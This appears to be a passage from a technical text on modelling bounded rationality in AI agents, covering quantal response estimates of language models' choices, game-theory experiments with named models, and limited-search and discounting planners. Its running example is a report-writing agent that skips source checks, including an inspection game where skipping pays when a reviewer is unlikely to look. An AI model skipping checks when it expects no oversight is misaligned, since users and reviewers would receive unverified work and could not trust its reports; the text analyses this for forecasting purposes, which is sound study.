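The alternative is to estimate β from the agent's choices. *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (Huang, Xia and Kong, 2026) did this for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Each question described two boxes of red and blue balls, gave the probability of picking each box, and stated the colour of a ball drawn from the box picked. The model wrote a short calculation and then named the box it thought the ball had come from. Varying the probabilities in steps of a fifth produced 400 scenarios, and the model was asked about each one 20 times at each of three temperatures.

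A correct answer was worth 1 and a wrong one −1. If the left box is correct with probability p, choosing left is worth 2p − 1 on average and choosing right is worth 1 − 2p. The last column below applies the fitted softmax rule to a close case, in which one box has a 55 per cent probability of being correct.

| Sampling temperature | Fitted β | Predicted choice of the likelier box, at 55% |
|---|---|---|
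| 0 | effectively infinite | 100% |
| 0.5 | 13.25 | 93% |
| 1 | 8.93 | 86% |

At a temperature of 0, the correct probabilities predicted the model's answers perfectly, so a higher β always fits better and the estimate has no upper limit. The model made no mistakes that the fit could detect on a fairly simple calculation, but it might make some on a harder one.

β falls as the temperature rises, but the data do not establish how fast. If the answer were a single token with a score proportional to its value, halving the temperature would double β, from 8.93 to 17.86. The fitted β rose by a factor of only 1.48. The reasoning that precedes the answer could account for the difference, but so could chance. On this scale the reported standard errors are about 5.1 at a temperature of 0.5 and 2.7 at 1, so the estimates are compatible with a doubling and also with no change between the two temperatures.

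Huang and colleagues also gave the model 500 multiple-choice mathematics questions. On one of them, setting the temperature to 0 removed most of the randomness but made the model's mistake more regular. The question asked in what ratio to mix two alloys. The model often worked out the correct ratio, 2:1, but the options listed it only in reverse, as 1:2. At a temperature of 0, the model chose 2:2 in 19 of 20 attempts. At a temperature of 1, it chose 1:2 in four of 20.

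In July 2026, Helzner examined less clear-cut decisions using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both also from 2024. In one task, the models chose which of several insurance claims to send for investigation. In the other, they chose between gambles on urns, some with partly unknown contents, with prizes from $0 to $3. Each problem offered two to four options from a pool of 30. Helzner collected 300 choices per model and task at each of five temperatures by showing about 100 problems in three orders.

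The model first wrote an assessment of each claim or gamble and then chose based on these assessments. Helzner converted the assessments into numbers and fitted a softmax rule to the choices, estimating β together with the model's beliefs and the values it placed on the outcomes. Here β measures how consistently the model maximises expected utility, which means choosing the option with the highest average value given its own beliefs. A high β therefore indicates consistency with the estimated beliefs and values, which may themselves be mistaken.

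| Model and task | Change in β per unit of temperature (90% interval) | Probability that β falls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insurance | −24.6 (−52.4 to −6.7) | 99% |
| GPT-4o, urns | −38.4 (−72.1 to −10.0) | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, insurance | −2.9 (−42.9 to 30.8) | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, urns | −15.0 (−52.2 to 19.6) | 77% |

GPT-4o became less consistent as the temperature rose in both tasks. The results for Claude are inconclusive. In the insurance task, the study could reliably detect only a fall of about 36 or more per unit of temperature, so it would have missed an effect as large as GPT-4o's. Claude's temperature range also ended at 1, compared with 1.5 for GPT-4o.

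On the urns, GPT-4o's estimated β was 110 at a temperature of 0, 107 at 0.3, 84 at 1 and 52 at 1.5. With outcome values running from 0 to 1, a β of 110 means the model chooses the better of two options 75 per cent of the time when they differ by 0.01, and a β of 52 means 63 per cent. The estimate at 0.3 is about twice the estimate at 1.5, but it would be five times as high if β were proportional to 1/temperature. Temperature matters for this model, but something else limits its measured consistency at low temperatures.

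That limit need not come from randomness in the model. Helzner's method starts from a prior distribution for β, centred on about 33 for the urns, which keeps the estimate finite even if the choices contain no mistakes. The method also has to infer the model's beliefs from its written assessments, and if those inferences are wrong, perfectly consistent choices will look noisy. Temperature affected both the assessments and the final choices, so the results don't show which stage became less reliable. The figure of 110 can't be compared with GPT-4o-mini's 13.25, because the two studies measure value on different scales and only the box questions came with known probabilities.

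### What remains at temperature 0

The variation that comes from drawing tokens at random should disappear at a sampling temperature of 0. A little variation can still remain, as the one differing answer to the alloy question shows. A likely cause is tiny rounding differences in the hardware's arithmetic, which can tip a near tie between two tokens and change the text that follows.

Errors built into the scores also remain at a temperature of 0. The agent trained with w = 1, for example, checks only a sample on every run, because its old habit outweighs the extra reward for full checking. This error is a bias, so averaging over repeated runs will not remove it.

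Differences between situations can also look like randomness to an observer who does not record them. Suppose A is worth 1 unit more than B, but the agent's scores favour whichever option comes first by 2 units. At a temperature of 0, the agent always chooses the first option. If A comes first in half the reports and B in the other half, the agent chooses each option half the time. An analyst who ignores the order will estimate β at 0, which means purely random choice, even though the order completely predicts the agent's choices. The wording of a request or the results of a web search can have a similar effect.

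For whole actions, then, the softmax rule summarises behaviour. Its β reflects the temperature, the sharpness of the scores, the course of the agent's reasoning, and any variation in its inputs the analyst has left out. A forecaster can separate some of these by running one prompt many times and then running many variants of it once each. If the choices vary only in the second test, lowering the temperature will do little to make the agent more predictable, and a β estimated from the single prompt will be too high for forecasting the agent's everyday work.

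## Quantal response when agents react to one another

The value of skipping the checks changes if a reviewer inspects some of the finished reports. Skipping is worthwhile for the agent when the reviewer is unlikely to look, and inspecting is worthwhile for the reviewer when the agent is likely to have skipped. Each must therefore predict what the other will do before it can value its own options. The standard prediction in game theory is the Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the strategies of the others. In an inspection game, the equilibrium usually involves randomising, because an agent that knew the reviewer's schedule could skip the checks whenever no inspection was due.

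In McKelvey and Palfrey's 1995 logit quantal response equilibrium (QRE), as in a Nash equilibrium, each player responds to the strategies the others actually use. But players choose by the softmax rule instead of always playing a best reply, so each responds to the others' noisy play. Security planners also use the softmax rule to model how attackers choose among targets.

### Solving a small game

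Asymmetric matching pennies shows how the calculation works. Goeree and Holt studied the game with people in 2001, and Foster (2026) gave it to language models in *Do Language Models Mix?*. Row wants to match Column's choice, and Column wants to avoid a match. In each cell below, the first number is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
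| Row plays Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Let p be the probability of Top and q the probability of Left. Row's expected payoff is kq + (1 − q) from Top and q + 2(1 − q) from Bottom, so Top's advantage is kq − 1. Similarly, Left's advantage over Right for Column is 1 − 2p. In the Nash equilibrium both advantages are zero, since a player who strictly preferred one action would not randomise. Therefore q = 1/k and p = 1/2. With k = 8, Row plays Top 50 per cent of the time and Column plays Left 12.5 per cent of the time.

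Under logit QRE, the two probabilities must satisfy

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(kq − 1))) and q = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(1 − 2p))).

Each probability depends on the other, so the solution is a fixed point, a pair of values that the two formulas return unchanged. One way to find it is to start from a guess and apply the formulas in turn. Suppose k = 8, β = 1, and Column initially splits evenly. Top is then worth 4.5 to Row and Bottom 1.5, so Row plays Top 95 per cent of the time. Left is then worth 1.05 to Column and Right 1.95, so Column plays Left 29 per cent of the time. This makes Top less attractive, and Row now plays it 79 per cent of the time. Further rounds give 36, 32 and 34 per cent for Left, and 87 and 83 per cent for Top. The values settle at about 84 per cent Top and 33 per cent Left.

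At β = 2 this procedure swings back and forth without settling, although a solution still exists. Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, use a more reliable method. They begin at β = 0, where everyone plays at random, and raise β gradually, starting each search from the previous solution. This also settles which solution to report in games that have several. For k = 8 the solutions are:

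| β | Top | Left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 77% | 43% |
| 1 | 84% | 33% |
| 2 | 82% | 22% |
| 5 | 68% | 14% |
| 10 | 60% | 13% |
| Infinite (Nash) | 50% | 12.5% |

When both players have the same β, Top's share rises and then falls as they become more precise. It peaks at about 85 per cent, near β = 1.2.

QRE does not require players to solve these equations, because people who play a game many times can learn how often the others choose each action. But it is a strong assumption that an agent has correct beliefs about an unfamiliar opponent it faces only once.

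### Why noise makes a player respond to its own prize

In the Nash equilibrium, raising Row's prize does not change how often Row plays Top. Column plays Left less often, by just enough to offset the larger prize. Column is willing to do this because Row plays its two moves equally often, which leaves Column indifferent between its own two.

Noise breaks this balance. If Row split evenly, Left and Right would be equally good for Column, and a softmax player chooses equally good actions equally often. Column would then play Left half the time instead of one time in eight, which would make Top the much better action for Row. Row therefore moves towards Top. This gives Column a reason to favour Right, but a noisy Column still plays Left often enough to keep Top the better action. At β = 1, raising k from 2 to 4 to 8 raises the probability of Top from 50 to 66 to 84 per cent. The probability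 of Left falls from 50 to 42 to 33 per cent, whereas in the Nash equilibrium it falls from 50 to 25 to 12.5 per cent.

People also respond to their own prize in the direction that QRE with a single β predicts, but more strongly. Foster reports that 96 per cent of Goeree and Holt's subjects chose Top when the payoffs had the proportions of the k = 8 game, whereas the model can predict at most 85 per cent.

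### Players with mistaken beliefs about each other

Level-k models drop the assumption that players have correct beliefs. A level-0 player chooses at random, and a player at each higher level makes the best reply to the level below. In the k = 8 game, a level-1 Row expects Column to split evenly and plays Top. A level-1 Column expects the same of Row and is indifferent. A level-2 Column expects Top and plays Right. A level-3 Row expects Right and switches to Bottom, so an extra step of reasoning can reverse the choice.

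In a cognitive-hierarchy model, each player believes the others are spread over all the levels below its own, in their true proportions. The share of players at level k usually follows a Poisson distribution, τ^k × e^(−τ) / k!, where k is the level (not the prize) and τ is the average number of steps. With τ = 2.5 and indifferent players splitting evenly, the model predicts 96 per cent Top and 14 per cent Left. The model can exceed the QRE ceiling because only level-0 players and indifferent Columns choose at random, while everyone else takes the action that looks best.

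*The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) fitted both kinds of model to choices made in guessing games. OpenAI's GPT-o1 averaged about three steps of reasoning, compared with just under two for the human subjects of an earlier experiment. A player earns the most by reasoning one step further than its opponent, so more steps do not always earn more.

QRE and the level-based models also make different predictions about the effect of information. If a user truthfully tells an agent how often its opponents choose each action, QRE predicts no change in the agent's behavior, because it assumes the agent's beliefs were already correct. In a level-k model, the same information can change the agent's choice completely.

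### Whether data can contradict QRE

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok object that QRE with unrestricted noise can fit any behaviour. Suppose that at k = 8 Column plays Left only 5 per cent of the time. Top is then worth 1.35 to Row and Bottom 1.95, yet Row plays Top 90 per cent of the time. A modeller can explain this by assuming that 90 per cent of the time Row overvalues Top by 1, and the rest of the time undervalues it by 9. These errors average zero, and they make Top look better exactly 90 per cent of the time. If the modeller chooses Column's errors in the same way, QRE fits both players' choices perfectly, but the fit is no evidence that either player responds to payoffs.

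The reply is to restrict the noise, and Goeree, Holt and Palfrey set out suitable restrictions in 2005 under the name regular QRE. A player must become more likely to choose an action when its value rises, and must choose better actions more often than worse ones. Logit QRE satisfies both conditions.

These conditions rule out most behaviour in the k = 8 game. If Column played Left less than 12.5 per cent of the time, Bottom would be Row's better action, so Row would play it more than half the time. Left would then be Column's better action, so Column would play Left more than half the time, which contradicts the assumption. Similar reasoning excludes the other cases. In any regular QRE, Row plays Top at least half the time and Column plays Left between 12.5 and 50 per cent of the time. These limits exclude more than four-fifths of all possible combinations, including the example in which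 Column plays Left 5 per cent of the time.

M equilibrium, a later proposal by Goeree and Louis, keeps the rule that players choose better actions more often but has no β to fit. It also allows wrong beliefs, as long as they rank the actions correctly. Row may think Left has a 90 per cent chance when the true figure is 20 per cent, because Top is the better action either way. In this game, M equilibrium sets the same limits on behaviour as regular QRE.

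### Six language models in the same game

In November 2026, Foster reported how six models played matching pennies when they could reason before answering. Each prompt described a single simultaneous choice against "another participant" and listed both players' earnings in dollars, although no money changed hands. Foster set k at 2, 4 and 8 and used three scales of prizes. To separate strategy from presentation, Foster presented every version of the game in 12 forms, which varied the actions' letter labels and order. Each open-weight model gave 1,440 replies per role and value of k, and each commercial model gave 360.

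The table shows the results at k = 8, with and without a tool that supplied random numbers.

| Model | Top, no tool | Left, no tool | Top, with tool | Left, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95.0% | 16.7% | 55.0% | 10.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.5% | 23.1% | 58.3% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 0.0% | 78.1% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.7% | 14.7% | 99.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 99.4% | 1.6% | 73.7% | 8.5% |
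| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 96.9% | 46.9% | 52.8% | 30.6% |

Without the tool, all six models responded to their own prize, as QRE predicts and Nash equilibrium does not. They played Top in 95 to 99.7 per cent of replies, which is close to the human figure and well above the maximum possible under QRE with one β. Giving each role its own β removes that limit, but the estimates are hard to believe. Gemma's choices would require a β of about 33 as Row and 1.8 as Column, although the same model played both roles.

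Regular QRE also fails for some of the models. At k = 8, Qwen and Gemini played Left less often than the 12.5 per cent minimum. At k = 4, where the minimum is 25 per cent, Haiku and Gemma fell below it as well. If Gemini met a copy of itself at k = 8, Row would almost always play Top against a Column that always played Right, earning 1 when Bottom would have earned 2. This comparison is not a direct test because the models faced an unnamed participant and may have expected someone unlike themselves.

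Gemini's written reasoning fits a level-k model better than QRE. As Row, it usually judged that Column would play Left often enough to make Top worthwhile, as a level-1 player would. As Column, it predicted that the large prize would attract Row and played Right, as a level-2 player would. These two beliefs are inconsistent, which level-k models allow but QRE does not. Gemini's play may also resemble people's partly because its training data described how people played. At the $100 scale, Gemini named Goeree or Holt in its reasoning as Row in 42 per cent of replies at k = 4 and 27 per cent at k = 8.

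### Fixed choices that look like mixing

A model can choose an action about half the time without randomising. At k = 2, Gemma as Row played Top in exactly half of its 1,440 replies, as the Nash equilibrium requires, but only because it always chose the first-listed action and Foster listed Top first in half the prompts. Nemotron's 46.9 per cent for Left has a similar cause, since as Column it chose the first-listed action in 95.5 per cent of its replies. Choices within a prompt were also nearly fixed when the payoffs favoured one action. At k = 4 and k = 8, Gemma played Top in all 40 replies to 65 of the 72 Row prompts.

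Fitting QRE to the pooled shares would treat these differences between prompts as randomness, even though a forecaster or an opponent who knew the exact prompt could predict many of the choices almost perfectly.

Choices varied somewhat within prompts, mainly when Haiku, Luna and Gemma played Column. Foster read a sample of the reasoning to find out why. In all 20 Haiku replies and all 10 Gemma replies in the Column sample, the model worked out the equilibrium mix, with a few errors by Haiku, and then argued for a single action. The models justified Right by its larger weight in the mix, and Left by treating the two actions as tied and picking the one with the higher joint earnings. The variation therefore came from which argument the model happened to write, not from an attempt to carry out the mix. In one reply as Row, Gemma noted that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then wrote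 "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

The scale of the prizes made little difference, which is a further problem for QRE. If β were a fixed number per dollar, multiplying all prizes by ten would have the same effect as raising β from 1 to 10, cutting Top from 84 to 60 per cent and Left from 33 to 13 per cent. In Foster's data, a tenfold increase moved no model's average share by more than 4.4 percentage points. People in similar games also respond little to payoff scale. A modeller can rescale each game before fitting β, but this assumes that the agent judges prizes only relative to one another.

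### What a source of random numbers changed

The tool returned a random number between 0 and 1, and the models chose whether to request one and how to use it. Haiku requested a number in nearly every decision, and its play came close to the Nash equilibrium. Gemma requested one in 98 per cent of decisions at k = 2 but in only 7 per cent at k = 4 and k = 8, where it kept playing Top almost every time.

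Foster used a second task to separate choosing a mix from carrying it out. The prompt described no game and told the model to choose one letter with a stated probability, such as one third. Without the tool, Qwen and Gemma each chose the more likely letter in all 3,840 replies where the two probabilities were unequal. With the tool, the average gap between stated and actual frequencies fell from about 18 percentage points to about 1 for both models. Gemma can therefore carry out a mix when it has random numbers and a stated probability, but in the game it usually settled on one action without requesting a number.

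Showing the models their earlier choices did not produce independent randomness either. When asked for an even split, five of the six mostly alternated between the letters, which brought the totals close to half but made each choice predictable from the one before.

An opponent could exploit the departures from equilibrium. Foster used half of each prompt's replies to find the opponent's best action and the other half to measure how much that action would earn. Without the tool, the opponent gained 16 to 56 per cent over its equilibrium payoff, depending on the model. With the tool, the gain was about 4 to 14 per cent against Qwen, Gemini, Gemma and Nemotron, and indistinguishable from zero against Haiku and Luna.

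Raising the sampling temperature did not work as a substitute for the tool. When Gemma answered without reasoning first, raising the temperature from 0.25 to 1.5 increased its share of Left choices at k = 8 from 28 to 32 per cent, further from the equilibrium share of 12.5 per cent.

### A simple rate predicts bluffing at least as well

*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) tested QRE on choices held out from the fitting, because a model can fit the data used to estimate it and still predict new choices badly. In the paper's main game, which is about bluffing, each player receives a private number from 1 to 6, claims a number at least that high, and sets a threshold above which it will challenge the other player's claim. The higher claim earns 3 points. If a challenged claim is a bluff, the challenger gains 4 points and the bluffer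 loses 4. If the claim is honest, the challenger loses 2 points and the other player gains 2.

In the computed equilibrium, a player always bluffs with a 1 or a 2 and never with a higher number. A claim of 3 or more has a one-in-three chance of being a bluff. Challenging it gains 4 points if it is a bluff and loses 2 points otherwise, so a challenge breaks even on average. When the private number is 3 or less, the equilibrium bluff rate is two thirds, while the language models' actual rates ranged from 11 to 73 per cent.

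Each model's usual bluff rate, fitted as a single number, predicted held-out choices as well as or better than every equilibrium and QRE version tested. For these data, QRE's account of incentives and opponents added no predictive value. A correctly specified QRE might do better, since the estimates of β relied on payoffs from an earlier description of the game, not the ones the models received, and on a fixed formula for how often each model expected a challenge.

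The fitted rate can be badly wrong when the prompt's wording changes. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun described the same incentives in more formal or minimal language, GPT-4o-mini's bluff rate rose from 8 per cent to about 65 per cent, while Claude Haiku 4.5's stayed near 59 per cent. QRE would not predict this rise either, because the payoffs were the same. The new versions dropped the word "bluff" and also displayed the permitted claims more prominently, so the cause of the rise is uncertain.

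The repeated prisoner's dilemma in the same study shows that a fitted β can be misleading. In each round, a player earns more by defecting, but both players earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The models cooperated in about 90 per cent of the rounds with valid replies. For all six models with usable data, however, the fitted β was approximately zero, which normally means random choice. The assumed values mostly favoured defection, so any higher β would have predicted even less cooperation. The models' behaviour was regular, and β was near zero because the values assigned to the actions were wrong.

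An earlier release of the study contained a more basic error. A limit on output length had cut off some models before they answered, and the software recorded a fixed action in place of each missing reply. In the prisoner's dilemma, this action was defection. It accounted for 78 per cent of Kimi K2's recorded moves, and that release described them as well-timed strategic defection, with a β of 1.10. The corrected version withdraws this result.

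### Adding levels of reasoning

Truncated QRE combines softmax choice with a cognitive hierarchy. *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 22 models and 13 one-shot games, with 30 trials of each game. Truncated QRE has two parameters, τ, which is the average level of reasoning, and γ, which adjusts for the game. A player at level k has β = γ × k, so players who reason further ahead also choose more precisely.

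The two parameters are meant to separate an agent's depth of reasoning from the difficulty of the game. If they do, an agent's τ should be fairly stable across games. But Jia and colleagues fitted both parameters separately for each game, and the estimates of τ varied widely. GPT-o1's τ was 4.74 in the basic competitive game and 0.14 in the basic game that mixed cooperation with conflict, while DeepSeek-R1's was 0.08 in the first and 2.72 in the second. In the competitive game, step-by-step prompting raised Claude 3 Opus's τ from 1.13 to 4.26 but lowered GPT-4o's from 1.54 to 0.51.

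The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and with so few trials some of the variation may be chance. Even so, an estimate of τ from one game is a poor basis for predicting a model's choices in another. A high τ shows only that the choices fit this account of reasoning better at a high level than at a low one, so it is not a general measure of ability.

### Allowing the players' choices to be correlated

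Ordinary QRE treats the players' random choices as independent. Zhao and colleagues proposed correlated QRE, which allows these choices to be correlated. It builds on correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and no player can gain by disobeying. Correlated QRE permits some gain from disobedience, up to a limit called a slack. It predicts the pattern of play closest to uniform randomness among those that keep the gains within their slacks.

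In its main form, correlated QRE has one slack parameter for every action of every player, while logit QRE has a single parameter, β. Correlated QRE therefore has four parameters in a game with two players and two actions each, ten with two players and five actions each, and nine with three players and three actions each. A two-by-two game has four outcomes whose probabilities add up to 1, so the model's four parameters are fitted to only three independent frequencies. All the comparisons measure fit on the data used to estimate the parameters, which favours the model with more parameters.

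Zhao and colleagues collected 201,600 decisions from six OpenAI models, ranging from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5, in 12 two-by-two games that earlier researchers had used with people. They scored each prediction by its divergence from the observed frequencies, where zero is a perfect match. For games between AI models, correlated QRE had an average divergence of 0.235 and logit QRE 0.243. However, logit QRE had the lower average divergence in seven of the 12 games, and it would have been slightly ahead overall if the most extreme game were excluded.

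Logit QRE also did better on pairings of a person with an AI model, with an average of 0.089 against 0.100. But people and models never played each other in these pairings. Zhao and colleagues multiplied their separate choice frequencies, which makes the choices independent by construction, as logit QRE assumes.

In seven games with three to seven actions per player, correlated QRE fitted better for 111 of 147 pairings of models and logit QRE for 24, with 12 undecided. But in two of these games, the average divergences reported for logit QRE are too high to be its best fit. At β = 0, logit QRE gives every outcome the same probability, so its best-fit divergence cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of outcomes. This limit is about 2.2 in one game, a three-by-three game with a reported average of 10.6, and 3.2 in the other, a five-by-five game with a reported average of 7.4. Without these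 two games, correlated QRE fitted better for 75 of 105 pairings and logit QRE for 18. Correlated QRE also fitted better in all 56 comparisons in a three-player game.

Real coordination probably does not explain these gains, because each model made its decision in a separate request, with no shared signal, no history and no information about which model it faced. The gains more likely come from the additional parameters, which can capture a tendency to favour particular actions. In a game where GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini almost always played the same pure equilibrium, logit QRE fitted better, because a high β can put nearly all the probability on one outcome, while correlated QRE spreads some of it over the others.

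## Planners with limited search

Unlike the agents in the softmax and quantal response models, a planner with limited search can make mistakes even when it chooses with perfect precision, because it can miscalculate the values of its options.

The simplest case is a myopic agent, which judges each option by its immediate result. A myopic report-writing agent values A (check every source) at 3, B (check a sample) at 5 and C (skip the checks) at 6, although their total values are 10, 9 and 4. It therefore skips the checks on every report, whereas the softmax rule over the totals, with β = 1, gave C a probability of 0.18 per cent.

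No value of β can close this gap. Applied to the total values, the softmax rule never makes C more likely than A, and it makes them equally likely only at β = 0. The analyst can keep the softmax rule but has to change the values. Applying it to the immediate values gives an agent that is both short-sighted and imprecise.

| Values the agent uses | β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totals | 1 | 73% | 27% | 0.18% |
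| Totals | 2 | 88% | 12% | 0.0005% |
| Immediate values | 1 | 3.5% | 26% | 70.5% |
| Immediate values | 2 | 0.2% | 12% | 88% |
| Immediate values | Infinite | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Raising β makes skipping rarer if the agent takes the later damage into account, and more common if it doesn't.

### Looking a fixed number of steps ahead

A depth-limited planner considers sequences of actions up to a fixed length. For each sequence, it adds the rewards along the way to a heuristic, which is an estimate of the value of the final situation. It then takes the first action of the sequence with the highest total. The myopic agent looks one step ahead and has a heuristic of zero. If it looked two steps ahead, its totals would include the later values and it would choose A.

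A good heuristic can make up for a shallow search. If the heuristic predicted later value exactly, looking one step ahead would be enough to choose perfectly. If it captured half of the later value, the agent would put A at 6.5, B at 7 and C at 5, and would choose B. A forecaster therefore needs to know how far the agent searches and how it evaluates the point where its search stops.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that, for an agent that always takes the action with the best local score, there is an environment in which it receives no reward while a better plan receives an arbitrarily large one. Beam search, which keeps several partial plans, does not remove the problem if the agent still ranks the plans by local scores. In the running example, an agent that keeps the two options with the highest immediate values discards A before it sees A's later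 benefit. But in some environments where every such agent receives no reward, looking one step further ahead is enough to find the best plan.

They also measured the effect in language-model agents that answer questions by following links through a database. The researchers set traps, first steps that looked good locally but led nowhere useful. Agents that followed the best local score took the trap 55.6 per cent of the time, agents using beam search 71.9 per cent, and agents with a short lookahead 23.6 per cent. After a first mistake, agents that followed the best local score recovered in 5.4 per cent of cases, those using beam search in 11.4 per cent, and those with lookahead in 22.4 per cent.

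These figures show how much a greedy rule hurts performance, but not whether language models follow one by default. The experimenters imposed the rule, and they used older models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B. Training can also make an agent's immediate scores reflect later consequences. On a set of simulated household tasks, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before acting succeeded 77.4 per cent of the time, compared with 77.8 per cent for the researchers' planning program, which simulates several steps ahead.

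### Discounting later results

An agent can also see the later results but give them too little weight. If the report-writing agent multiplies later value by a factor δ, it values checking every source at 3 + 7δ, checking a sample at 5 + 4δ, and skipping the checks at 6 − 2δ. It skips the checks when δ is below 1/6, checks a sample when δ is between 1/6 and 2/3, and checks every source when δ is above 2/3. With a moderate discount, the agent therefore consistently chooses the second-best option.

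The model by Abels and colleagues also includes a different kind of short-sightedness, in which the agent sometimes considers only the current step. If this happens on 20 per cent of reports and the agent is otherwise perfect, it chooses A 80 per cent of the time and C, which skips the checks, 20 per cent of the time. An agent that instead discounts the future with δ = 0.5 always chooses B.

Under exponential discounting, each extra step of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion, so the agent's ranking of two future rewards stays the same as they approach. Under hyperbolic discounting, the agent divides the value of a reward at delay d by 1 + kd, where k sets the strength of the discount. Value falls fastest at short delays, which can reverse the agent's preferences as the rewards approach. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and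 Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, and so takes the $100 when the thirtieth day comes.

The same reversal can occur in the running example. Suppose that k = 1 and the later value arrives one step after the report.

| When the agent compares the options | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps before the report | 2.75 | 2.67 | 1.50 |
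| At the time of the report | 6.50 | 7.00 | 5.00 |

The agent plans to check every source and then checks only a sample. A naive agent does not predict this change of mind, because it assumes that its future self will keep today's ranking of the options. A sophisticated agent predicts it, because it knows that its future self will discount again from that later point in time. The sophisticated agent would therefore give up a little value to schedule the full checks in advance, if it could, while the naive agent would see no need.

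Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with two people who both prefer a vegetarian café to a doughnut shop. The naive one takes the shortest route toward the café, passes the doughnut shop and gives in. The sophisticated one takes a longer route to avoid the temptation. An analyst who left out discounting might conclude that the naive person preferred doughnuts. In the formal model, both people apply the softmax rule to their discounted values, so each has a discount k as well as a precision β.

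*Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) explains that knowing about its own bias helps an agent only up to a point. Suppose a task takes 10 units of effort today, 12 tomorrow and 14.4 the day after, and the agent counts immediate effort as 1.3 times its real size. A naive agent, which doesn't foresee its future bias, compares 13 with 12 today and decides to wait. Tomorrow it compares 15.6 with 14.4 and waits again, so it ends up spending 14.4. A sophisticated agent foresees the second delay, compares 13 with 14.4, and does the task today. But if it counted immediate effort as 1.5 times its real size, it would compare 15 with 14.4 and put the task off despite knowing about its bias.

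Researchers have fitted discount curves to language models' choices between money now and more money later. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offered models $1,000 immediately or various amounts after 1 to 60 months. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's answers closely, and across several models the hyperbolic fit improved with model size while the exponential fit got worse. But *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that, for most of the models it tested, the probability of choosing the later reward did not consistently rise with the extra money or fall with the delay. A discount rate would be a poor summary of those models' choices.

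Even an orderly curve is little evidence of how an agent plans. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) notes that researchers use these choices because they separate preference from planning. Both rewards appear in the question, so the model has nothing to search for. An agent might choose the later reward and still overlook a consequence ten actions away.

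### Planning a little, then replanning

Many agents plan part of the way, carry out that part and then plan again. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, turned this into a model with the following steps:

1. If the agent already has a plan for the current situation, it takes the next action in the plan.
2. If the plan has run out or something unexpected has happened, the agent draws a random search budget, which is the number of situations it will explore before it stops.
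3. It explores the situations that look promising, judging each by the cost of getting there plus a heuristic estimate of the remaining distance to the goal.
4. When it reaches the goal or uses up the budget, it adopts the path to the last situation it selected and starts to follow it.

The budget averages 38 situations under the main settings in the experiments. In the third step, the softmax rule makes the agent more likely to explore better-looking situations next. The planning is therefore random, but the agent carries out each plan without further noise. A forecaster who recognises the plan can predict the next few actions with confidence, until the agent replans and the uncertainty returns.

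A planner with limited search can make mistakes that it cannot undo. In one test puzzle, the agent wants a gem behind two locked doors, and each key works only once. The agent uses its first key on the nearer door because doing so brings it closer to the gem. It should have collected two more keys first, and now it is stuck.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to judge which gem an agent was after at several points along ten paths. The replanning model's inferences correlated at 0.89 with the average human judgement, compared with 0.51 for a model with softmax noise at each action. Like the maze experiment by Baker and colleagues, this comparison tests how people interpret behaviour, not how agents choose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested the model on puzzles that five people had solved. Three-quarters of the way through, it ranked the true goal first for 79 per cent of the paths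 in the gem puzzle and 73 per cent in a word-building puzzle, although it had no information about how these people planned.

Real agents also slip while carrying out a sound plan. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues added a tremble, a small probability that the agent takes an action other than the planned one. When an agent had locked itself out of reach of its gem, people still recognised the goal, and so did the model that combined limited planning with trembles. The softmax model's inference shifted towards the one gem that the agent could still reach. In the word-building puzzle, the softmax model matched people's judgements well even when the agent had planned badly. The researchers suspect that this is because the agent could correct those mistakes in one or two moves, which makes them look like slips. Softmax noise may therefore be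 an adequate substitute for a model of poor planning when errors are brief and reversible, but not when they put the goal out of reach.

Some language-model agents follow such a schedule by design. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) includes agents told to write a high-level plan at regular intervals and take single actions in between. The forecaster knows when such an agent will replan and has to estimate only how good its plans are.

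### Inferring the size of the search

If the forecaster doesn't know how much an agent searches, this can be estimated from its choices. Jacob and colleagues call the unknown quantity a latent inference budget. They assume that the agent draws a budget each time it acts and then runs a search of that size, so that

P(action) = Σ P(budget) × P(action | budget), summed over possible budgets.

The fitting procedure estimates the budget probabilities, and where necessary the rewards, that best explain the observed actions. Running a separate search for every possible budget could be very slow, so Jacob and colleagues use searches that can stop at any point and still return an answer. A search to depth 20 passes through depths 1 to 19, so a single run gives the prediction for every budget.

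The researchers tested the method in three settings. The first used computer-generated agents that searched to depths from 1 to 20 in mazes with five exits. The model predicted 44 per cent of held-out actions correctly, against 20 per cent for a softmax model and 16 per cent for a model that always assumed a depth of 20. It also recovered the agents' depths almost perfectly, while the softmax model's fitted β hardly differed between shallow and deep searchers. But the agents followed the same model that the researchers were fitting, so the test shows only that the method works when its assumptions hold.

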